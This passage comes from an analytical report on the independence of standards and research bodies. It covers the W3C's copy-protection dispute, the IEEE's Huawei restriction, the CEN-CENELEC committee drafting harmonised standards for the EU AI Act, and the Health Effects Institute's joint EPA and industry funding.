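The W3C seems to fall outside all four combinations. It was 26 years old in 2020, one year short of the midpoint between young and old, and earlier research that Antoine cites ranks it above the IETF in informal autonomy. Either the earlier research overstated the W3C's autonomy or the measure does not capture what its staff and director did.

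The study's largest gap, which Antoine acknowledges, is that it does not examine any decisions. It also does not examine the influence of governments. Two disputes help fill these gaps, one at the W3C over a decision that its corporate members wanted, and one at the IEEE over a government order.

### The W3C and copy protection

Film studios insist that video services encrypt what they stream. In the 2000s, browsers played this video through plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight. In 2012, engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed replacing the plug-ins with Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets a web page use a decryption component in the browser to unlock a film. The W3C took up the work, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined in 2013 and objected.

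The EFF worried mainly about US law, which forbids people to break digital locks and which courts have sometimes applied even when the purpose is lawful. A researcher who found a security flaw in a decryption component, or a programmer who adapted a film for blind viewers, might be sued. In 2016 the EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C members promised not to use the law against people who broke the locks for lawful purposes. The W3C had a precedent, because it already required companies to license their patents free of charge for use in its standards.

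Members did not agree on the promise, and the W3C did not impose it. In July 2017 Berners-Lee approved the interface over the remaining objections. The EFF gathered enough support from other members to force the first appeal vote in the W3C's history. Members voted 108 to 57 for publication, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard in September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

This dispute tested the W3C's independence from industry, specifically from the members that pay it and build browsers. The formal rules worked as written. The EFF paid small dues but got a hearing, an appeal and a ballot in which its vote counted as much as Google's. But most of the members were companies. The EFF's objection also concerned the law rather than the design, and a process built to repair technical flaws had no obvious way to deal with it.

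Supporters of the interface had a strong argument that refusal would have changed little. The main browsers had already adopted it, and Netflix was using it. Without a W3C standard, viewers would still have watched encrypted video, perhaps through worse software with less privacy protection. But the W3C's inability to stop copy protection does not justify giving up the promise, which was a condition on the use of its own name and process. The W3C could have withheld its endorsement until members accepted that condition, as it does with patents.

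That would have risked the companies developing the interface elsewhere, as the browser makers had done with HTML. The W3C was probably more afraid of losing their cooperation than their fees, although there is no record of any company making a threat. Nearly a third of the votes were against, so the result was not a simple industry takeover. On the narrower question of the promise, however, the decision favoured the companies that controlled the digital locks at the expense of researchers and users, as capture theory predicts.

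### The IEEE and Huawei

The IEEE is a New York-based association of engineers with more than 400,000 members worldwide. It publishes a large share of the research in electrical engineering and writes the standards behind Wi-Fi. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a list of firms to which exporting American technology requires a licence.

Later that month the IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. It reasoned that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei engineer might be an illegal export, since the manuscript might count as technology under the export rules. Huawei employees could still attend and vote in standards meetings. Chinese scientists protested, some resigned from editorial posts, and the China Computer Federation suspended contact with one of the IEEE's societies. On 2 June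 the IEEE lifted the restriction, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

This dispute tested the IEEE's independence from the government whose laws it must follow. Fear of penalties was enough to make the IEEE's lawyers read the rules broadly, without a government request or American money conditional on excluding Huawei. Protest may have led the IEEE to ask for a clarification sooner, because its journals need thousands of unpaid reviewers, many of them Chinese. But the clarification came from the U.S. government, and the IEEE would have had to keep the restriction if the answer had been different.

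The IEEE is among the more autonomous bodies on Antoine's measure. This episode is compatible with that, because the IEEE's strong rules and long history protect it from companies but not from export laws. Moving abroad offers some protection. The foundation for RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about such restrictions, although its American members remain subject to US law.

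Standards bodies that publish everything are better protected from US export rules, which largely exempt information that anyone can read. The IEEE had trouble with these rules because peer review is confidential. The IETF drafts its standards on public mailing lists, so a Huawei engineer who takes part receives only information that is available to everyone. Uncertainty still kept some American companies from sharing technology in standards groups where Huawei was present, and in June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that explicitly allowed such sharing.

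Huawei is now a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's projects publish their specifications and code, which should keep most of their work outside current export rules. But the Linux Foundation is an American organisation, and a future administration could write stricter rules for AI.

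## European standards bodies and the AI Act

In the European Union, a standard can gain legal force as well as the market power that the IETF and the W3C rely on. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements, for instance that a toy must not injure a child, and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. These bodies write harmonised standards to support such laws at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the same method.

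The Act places its heaviest duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. These duties include managing the system's risks, using suitable data and arranging for human oversight, but the Act gives few details of how to meet them. For example, it requires that the risks remaining after a provider has taken precautions be "acceptable", but does not specify what counts as acceptable for a particular product.

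### From request to legal effect

CEN and CENELEC are private nonprofit associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Danish standards body provides its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. A standard for the AI Act goes through these stages:

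1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the subjects and sets a deadline.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft by consensus. National bodies appoint them, but at this stage they speak for themselves and their employers.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country may comment through the national body.
4. The national bodies vote.
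5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
6. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
7. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

A provider may comply without following the standard, but it then has to persuade the authorities without the presumption of conformity. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess themselves, with no outside inspector. The standard gives them criteria for that assessment, so most will probably use it.

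### Counting the experts

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group in Brussels that tracks corporate lobbying, asked the secretariat for one and got no reply. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom others had named in posts or conference programmes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reported the result:

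| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission conceded that industry made up "the majority of participants", but it put the number of registered experts at more than 200. The group's count therefore missed at least 57 people. The corporate share of 200 experts would be 39 per cent if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per cent if all of them did.

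JTC 21's own survey suggests otherwise. Its task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. A trade union representative chairs the task group, so it had no obvious reason to present industry favourably. But the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, so the response rate and the definitions are hard to check.

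The two results may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Companies alone account for 38 per cent in Corporate Europe Observatory's table, and a self-employed consultant could well have ticked "independent" on the questionnaire. Whether consultants should be counted as industry depends on who pays them, but they do not have to declare their clients.

There is less evidence that a few very large companies dominate. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company employees, about 13 people, worked for American corporations, and civil society had the same number. Microsoft and IBM had four each. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on interviews, many of them anonymous, for this part of its argument. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each, and one expert described people from seven countries who voiced the same view and turned out to have "the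 same line manager".

The national committees also matter because they decide how the national bodies vote. Industry held more than half the places on the French committee, where civil society held 4 per cent, and 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, but may have done much to shape it. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, the number of members is a poor measure of influence, and a company that pays one engineer to write standards full time may have more influence than ten members who only follow the work.

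### Lent time

CEN and CENELEC get their income from national bodies' fees, Commission grants, and the sale of standards, mostly through those same national bodies. They do not pay the experts who draft the standards. The experts' employers pay their salaries and usually their travel.

Since no money changes hands, one can only estimate the value of this time. If the 78 people from companies and consultancies each gave a tenth of their working year to this one committee, and each cost an employer €150,000 a year, their time would be worth about €1.2 million a year, equivalent to about eight people working full time.

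An employer that lends staff time gains more influence than it would by giving the same sum in cash. It chooses the subject and the person, and can recall that person at any time, while a cash donor has to rely on the recipient to spend the money well. The employer may also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. A pooled fund, which separates donors from spending decisions, offers no protection here because the companies contribute through their staff's participation.

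Outsiders also cannot calculate how concentrated this support is. The European Commission said that the committee's platform records which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The effective number of payers is therefore unknown for JTC 21, although it is easy to calculate for ICANN or the Agentic AI Foundation.

The EU tries to redress the balance by paying for some of the other side's time. It funds four organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds:

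| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | the environment | €0.83 million |
| ETUC | workers | €0.37 million |

The four EU-funded groups have €4.2 million in total to cover their work across several hundred technical committees. They have no votes but have some influence over the drafting. For the AI Act standards, SBS leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the central subjects, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU covers most of their costs for this work, so they depend heavily on the Commission, which judges the standards. A consumer group that thinks the Commission has approved a weak standard would have to criticise its main funder to say so.

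### A fight over the meaning of risk

The best evidence on whether industry gets the standards it wants comes from the first one that JTC 21 finished for the Act. It covers quality management systems, the procedures providers use to keep their products in line with the law. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, had already published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it, according to an expert who worked at both the European and international levels and spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory.

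The problem was that 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert said the organisational definition would have let a company balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled that 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements, and JTC 21 went through it line by line and wrote a European standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing from the beginning.

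The companies that reportedly wanted the international text did not get it, even though a Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited JTC 21's work on the subject. The Commission's power to refuse a standard and objections from experts on the committee decided the outcome, which took more than a year to settle. The episode is weaker evidence about milder forms of influence, because an official can spot a wrong central definition more easily than a "should" where there ought to be a "shall". More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts, and insiders said that almost everyone involved at the international level works for a large technology company.

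### The checks that public bodies hold

Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found, among other problems, that some requirements had the wrong level of detail. The Commission is doing these reviews itself for the AI Act, whereas for earlier laws it used outside consultants, including EY, which also has people on JTC 21.

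After the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. As with ICANN's reconsideration requests, the body that made the decision also rules on complaints about it.

The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards or deliver inadequate ones. In February 2026 it was not planning to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

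Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made the Commission more accountable for harmonised standards. One of them, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and walls cracked. The builder sued the supplier of the crushed stone beneath it, under a contract that referred to an Irish standard implementing a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. The Court of Justice held that it could. The Commission had requested the harmonised standard, monitored its drafting and published its reference, so the standard formed part of EU law.

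The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned access to harmonised standards. The Commission had refused two nonprofits' requests for copies, mostly of toy safety standards, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court found an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that form part of the law. The ruling threatens an important source of income for the standards bodies, since buyers have less reason to pay for a document that the Commission must hand over on request.

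Neither ruling settled what the public may see while a standard is being drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025, asking for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission answered that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied by letter that the court had taken no position on such documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

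The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

The Commission links the secrecy to how the standards bodies make money. Experts assign the rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the resulting standards. The IETF can afford to work in public and give its standards away because income from the .org domain covers much of its costs. Opening up JTC 21 fully would probably require another source of funding to replace sales revenue.

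### Late standards and a later law

The first deadline for the AI standards was April 2025. When CEN and CENELEC missed it, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in the same month, so even meeting the new deadline would have left providers almost no time to adapt.

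In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, which lets them publish a standard without a final vote if the public enquiry on the draft is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that the committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. National bodies still have their say during the enquiry, but if a consumer group finds a flaw at that stage, the standard may acquire legal effect before anyone fixes it. The enquiry is one of the few formal openings for groups without votes, so the shortcut disadvantages them more than the companies that take part in drafting.

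In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists missing standards among the reasons for the change.

| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

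Private bodies had thus gained a power that they had never formally been given, because their delay helped to postpone a law by sixteen months. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the work. None offered proof, and a shortage of people to draft the standards, the newness of the subject and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 would account for much of the delay. The Commission had also weakened its own bargaining position by not preparing common specifications. In the terms of resource dependence theory, the EU depended on CEN and CENELEC for standards that it had not arranged to get elsewhere.

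EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, came out in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Under its reading of the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, the Commission must now disclose the standard's text to anyone who asks. In October, the Parliament's researchers counted no other harmonised standard for the Act.

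Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 items published by JTC 21, including a technical report on data quality and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, and 35 in development. JTC 21 has not yet published the standards on which the Act's protection of individuals will mostly depend, such as those on risk management. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It points their providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

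The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, set firmer deadlines and clarify when common specifications may replace standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would also let other standards organisations contribute, which would end CEN and CENELEC's position as nearly the only suppliers but might bring in consortia where companies hold seats directly. When the Commission ordered the AI standards, it reportedly passed over ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other business groups signed, welcomes the proposal's aims and calls for stronger representation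 of small firms.

### Expertise and value judgements

Critics object above all to the use of harmonised standards for fundamental rights. These standards used to cover matters such as toy flammability, and the AI Act is the first law to extend them to rights. The consumer federation BEUC argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that legislators should not let standards bodies define rights or ethical values. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has worked in those bodies for years, accepts that they are useful for technical detail but told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about rights.

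In its defence, the Commission argues that the work needs highly technical people, most of whom work in industry, and that the companies that will use the standards know what is feasible. This argument has considerable force, because a rule that engineers cannot test does not protect anyone. However, it is stronger for some parts of a standard than for others.

Suppose a program shortlists 30 per cent of the men who apply for a job and 24 per cent of equally qualified women, a ratio of 0.8. Engineers are qualified to decide how to measure the ratio, how large a sample to use and how to keep records. Whether 0.8 is good enough depends on how much unequal treatment a society will accept, and engineers are no better placed to judge that than job applicants are. The program passes if the standard sets the minimum at 0.8 and fails if the minimum is 0.9. If the standard requires only measurement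 and documentation, the provider decides what ratio is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to favour process over outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that its February 2025 exercise had confirmed that it could review the drafts itself, which also weakens the claim that officials lack expertise. Reviewing is quicker than writing, though, and the Commission may still be unable to write 35 standards. It mainly lacks staff time, which the EU could pay for. If eight full-time people is roughly right for the corporate contribution, the EU could match it for a small part of what a sixteen-month delay costs. Finding eight people who know current systems well and do not work for their makers would be harder, since the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization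 strategy* (2025) notes a shrinking pool of technical experts.

The present arrangement provides some accountability. The Commission rejected one unsuitable standard, the courts can interpret the rest, and governments can object to them. But nearly every check depends on the Commission, which also set the deadlines and is under pressure to have standards it can cite before December 2027. This makes it harder for the Commission to reject a mediocre draft.

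Legislators, or the Commission in common specifications, would answer much of the criticism by setting limits such as the 0.8 above and leaving JTC 21 to work out how to test for them. Publishing the name of each expert's employer would also help. The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standards bodies because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out every company that makes AI systems. That is a good reason to reject the conflict rule, but it does not apply to publishing employers' names, which would exclude nobody.

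## The Health Effects Institute: half public money, half car industry money

Companies support the European AI committee mainly by lending it engineers. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, takes money from the car industry but keeps industry employees off its board and committees. The industry has traditionally paid half of HEI's core budget, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the car makers, has paid the other half. HEI funds research on how air pollution affects health, then reviews and publishes the results. Regulators use the results when they set limits, but HEI does not write standards itself.

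### Why opponents paid for the same research

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were already on bad terms, and each suspected the other of producing studies to suit its own case. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Daniel Greenbaum, then HEI's president, called the result "dueling, defensive science".

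The distrust had some basis. Jasanoff (1992) recounts that in 1977 the EPA faced a hostile subcommittee of its Science Advisory Board over a proposed ozone limit. The agency tried to bypass the subcommittee by asking a separate panel, led by a scientist known for wanting stricter controls, to approve the limit. In 1981, under a president who favoured deregulation, the agency defended its hands-off policy on formaldehyde with a panel made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff. The EPA's science could therefore favour stricter or looser regulation, depending on who ran the agency.

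In 1978 and 1979 the EPA's administrator and the heads of the car companies agreed that an independent body should do the research, and HEI opened in 1980. Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered removed, was its first chair and served until 2001.

### From research plan to published report

An HEI study goes through six stages:

1. Every five years HEI writes a research plan after consulting the EPA, the companies, scientists and environmental groups.
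2. A Research Committee invites applications, selects studies by competition and oversees them.
3. The board checks the selection process and gives final approval for the money.
4. The researchers write a full report of every analysis, including those that found nothing. They may also publish in journals without HEI's permission.
5. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in the study, examines the report and writes a commentary on it. At least two statisticians take part, and HEI has a contractual right to the underlying data.
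6. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge.

The funders have a say in the first stage and none in the other five. Their main power is over the board. The EPA administrator and the companies must both agree to its members, none of whom may be a current employee of a sponsor. The board then appoints the two committees without consulting the sponsors, according to the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), the record of a workshop at which Greenbaum spoke. Sponsors' employees may not sit on the committees either.

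HEI separates selection from review because people who chose a study and oversaw it for years have a stake in its success. Its rule on publishing everything guards against chance findings. If a study tests 40 possible links between pollutants and illnesses, and none is real, about two will still look real at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A journal may print those two and ignore the other 38, as Greenbaum (2012) warned Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*.

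HEI also takes no policy positions. Its board feared that if HEI ever endorsed a limit, people would read all its later research as a defence of that endorsement.

Most descriptions of how well this works come from HEI's own staff. An early outside check was *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO counted 49 projects with an estimated cost of $15 million, but only four were complete, so there was little output to judge. HEI's reputation comes mostly from a project it finished in 2000.

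### The reanalysis of the particle studies

In the 1990s two American studies linked fine particles to early death. These particles come largely from burning fuel and, at less than 2.5 micrometres across, are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s. After allowing for smoking and other personal risks, it found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989. It found a difference of 17 per cent between the most and least polluted of the 50 cities with data on fine particles.

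In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results when it set the first national limits on fine particles. The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups had attacked both studies after the agency proposed the limits, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*. Critics suggested that the researchers had not properly allowed for inactivity or tobacco smoke, and that a few years of pollution readings could not represent decades of exposure. They wanted the raw data so they could check, and some argued that the public had a right to any data that federal money had helped produce. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and the data included their health records.

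Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed the EPA, which urged Harvard and the Cancer Society to open their data to other analysts. In April 1997 James Ware, a Harvard dean and a Six Cities co-author, asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it full access to the data. The Cancer Society later did the same. The EPA and industry both supported the project.

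The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the precautions HEI took. Its board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work and excluded anyone with ties to the original studies. Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked for conflicts such as research done to support a position on the particle limits, close collaboration with the original authors, or involvement in the EPA's own review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team had to keep the records in a secure facility and return or dispose of them at the end. Another panel, drawn partly from HEI's Review Committee, then reviewed the results.

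The team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few mistakes. The Six Cities data, for instance, lacked 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths, but the missing years were less than 1 per cent of the follow-up. The team could not audit the Cancer Society's pollution data, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same answer.

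The two studies compared cities with different gaps in pollution, so their headline figures are not directly comparable. Both used a model in which each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air multiplies the death rate by the same factor. If *d* is the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest city, the relative risk for a gap of 10 micrograms is

risk per 10 micrograms = (relative risk)^(10 ÷ *d*)

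For the Six Cities reanalysis, that is 1.28^(10 ÷ 18.6) = 1.14, or a death rate 14 per cent higher.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between cleanest and dirtiest city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Relative risk, original | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Per 10 micrograms, original | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Per 10 micrograms, reanalysis | 1.14 | 1.07 |

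Both of the reanalysis's estimates were only slightly higher than the originals. The two studies differed much more from each other, with one estimating about twice as much extra risk as the other. Repeating the calculations could not settle which was closer to the truth.

The team then tried to make the result disappear by changing the assumptions. Adding personal factors such as exercise, lung function and marital status changed little. Three other changes mattered more:

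- *Falling pollution.* Particle levels declined during the Six Cities study. When the model took account of that, the link with deaths shrank substantially but remained statistically significant.
- *Neighbouring cities.* Cities near one another tend to have similar air and similar death rates, so 154 cities provide less evidence than 154 unrelated places would. Every method of correcting for this reduced the estimates somewhat.
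- *Sulfur dioxide.* This gas also comes from burning fuel. Adding it to the model weakened the link between particles and deaths, while its own link with deaths persisted.

The sulfur dioxide result was the most awkward for the EPA. If the gas or something that accompanies it causes part of the harm, limiting particles alone may save fewer lives than the agency expected. The reviewers cautioned that the correction for neighbouring cities may have been too strong for particles, which drift across whole regions, and so made the gas look relatively more important. They agreed with Krewski's team that the deaths might be due to "more than one component of the complex mix" of pollutants.

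### How the two sides took it

The EPA could cite the report as outside confirmation of the studies behind its limits, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2002. Opponents could cite its sulfur dioxide finding and the reviewers' statement that no single study of this kind can establish cause. The car and engine makers kept funding HEI, although the report had just strengthened the case for limits that would affect them.

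The argument over the raw data continued because critics still could not run their own tests. HEI had agreed not to share the data without the original researchers' written consent. A House committee subpoenaed the data in 2013. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how the Six Cities researchers were accused of "secret science" for protecting their participants' records.

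Later research has mostly supported the original findings. HEI's longer follow-up of the Cancer Society's participants confirmed the risks and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). But Kemp and Van Doren (2025), writing for the Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, still call the link between fine particles and mortality uncertain.

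HEI therefore resolved the narrower dispute over whether the original researchers had handled their data properly. Any clear answer would have displeased one of its funders, so the answer is weak evidence of independence. Better evidence is that HEI published the findings that complicated the EPA's case alongside those that supported it.

### Doubts about the design

Some critics see any industry money as a reason for doubt. At the National Academies workshop, Nicholas Chartres, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed that scientists must disclose conflicts of interest but said disclosure does not protect the science from influence. HEI says it does more than disclose, because sponsors cannot choose, supervise or review a study.

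HEI has published results unwelcome to each side. At its sponsors' urging, it paid for three studies of people exposed to low levels of particles, covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. All three linked even these levels to harm, which supports stricter limits. Another study exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on the heart, a result that gives no reason to tighten limits. But Greenbaum chose these examples, and they show only that HEI publishes what it finds. Sponsors could still influence which questions HEI studies, because they help shape its five-year plan.

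Another complaint is that HEI's remit is too narrow. Its early charter, quoted in Watson's *Project History and Organization*, covered only "the health effects of emissions from motor vehicles". The version in EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* adds "other environmental pollutants", and HEI now also studies oil and gas drilling and air pollution in Africa and Asia. It has widened its scope largely by finding new funders, including foundations and development banks. HEI may still not study a harmful pollutant if none of its funders is interested in it.

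HEI's silence on policy also leaves other people to explain what the research implies. Greenbaum told the workshop that regulators have quoted only part of a study's conclusions and that industry advocates have dropped the caveats. HEI writes to them to correct the record, which is a mild remedy. In India Environment Portal's interview *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, HEI's representative was asked how it stays unbiased with half its money from industry, and began with its rule against taking policy positions. But in 1991 an HEI panel on asbestos in buildings recommended strong steps to minimise exposure, which is hard to distinguish from a policy position.

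HEI's most obvious weakness is its dependence on two sources of money. In 2000 it typically got half its funding from the EPA and half from 28 companies. If the companies paid equal shares, HEI had the equivalent of about four equal funders. Because the companies largely want the same things from the EPA, the number is closer to two. Losing either source would halve HEI's core budget and leave it funded by only one party to the dispute.

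### A smaller federal share

That has partly happened. The EPA's five-year commitments to HEI's air pollution research have been:

| Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | $25 million | $5 million |
| April 2020 to March 2025 | $25 million | $5 million |
| September 2025 to August 2030 | $15 million | $3 million |

The first figure is from EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) and the last is from HigherGov, a database of government awards. The newest grant is 40 per cent smaller than the previous one and began five months after that one ended.

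HEI did better than many other recipients of EPA grants. In 2025 the EPA cancelled research grants partway through, including one for a study of how heat and air pollution affect children in New York State (The 19th, 2025). It also closed the country's leading laboratory for studying how air pollution affects people (Wittenberg, 2025, *RFK Jr. Wants More Air Pollution Research*). HEI's work matters more as the agency does less of its own research, but a signed five-year grant is less secure than it looks because the agency has cancelled others.

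The Health Effects Institute's annual report (2025) shows that EPA grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, partly because the old grant had run out. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, so the EPA's share of the two together fell from 45 per cent to 30 per cent. If EPA grants were $3 million a year and industry kept paying the same amount, that share would recover to about 36 per cent.

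Over the same year, EPA contracts for HEI's separate energy research more than doubled, to $5.1 million. Including these contracts, the EPA provided 56 per cent of HEI's total revenue. HEI therefore came to rely more on the EPA overall, while its air pollution research relied more on industry. The additional EPA money was earmarked, while the grant that supports HEI's own research plan shrank.

HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million in mid-2025. Only $2.1 million of that was free of donors' restrictions, enough to cover about seven weeks of spending.

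An older version of the Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* called HEI's funding "balanced". The current version calls it "joint", which is more accurate. HEI could restore the balance by taking less from industry, but that would cut its funding for this work from about $8 million a year to about $6 million.

HEI still produces research relevant to current disputes. One of its 2025 reports found that national exhaust limits had probably reduced harm to newborns over the long term, while local measures against traffic jams had done little. The new grant should pay for 20 to 40 more studies by 2030.

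### What needs an opponent

The shift in shares may matter less than a change in what the two funders want. In June 2026 car makers urged a court not to reinstate the vehicle climate standards that the EPA had repealed (Guillén 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). In July the agency proposed weakening its pollution rules for heavy trucks, and trucking groups welcomed the plan (Domonoske 2026, *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*). HigherGov lists both clean air and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the goals of HEI's new grant. The grant comes from the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the air rules, whereas the agency's research office used to present the partnership. The listed goals may be little more than standard wording, but HEI's two main funders are now on the same side in these disputes.

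A body with a single funder could still use much of HEI's design. It could separate the people who select studies from those who review them, publish every result, keep sponsors' employees off its committees and decline to take policy positions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) includes HEI among five funding models for bodies that check AI systems, and draws mainly on its separation of selection from review.

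Three other parts need a second, roughly equal funder that wants something different. One is the funders' joint approval of the board. While the funders disagree, each can block the other's partisans, leaving people both can tolerate. If they agree, they can block anyone who might trouble them both, such as a scientist who favours much stricter limits. Because the board appoints the committees, a biased board could gradually undo the separation between them.

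Joint funding also protects HEI against either funder's threats to leave. If the car makers stopped paying after an unwelcome finding, the EPA could keep funding the research alone, and the companies would lose their say over the board. The EPA would face the same problem if it left. But if both funders had the same complaint, they could leave together without either losing influence to the other.

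The third is the research plan. Opposed funders will each propose questions that the other would prefer to avoid. Funders who agree may both be content to leave some questions alone, and later review cannot make up for studies that HEI never commissioned.

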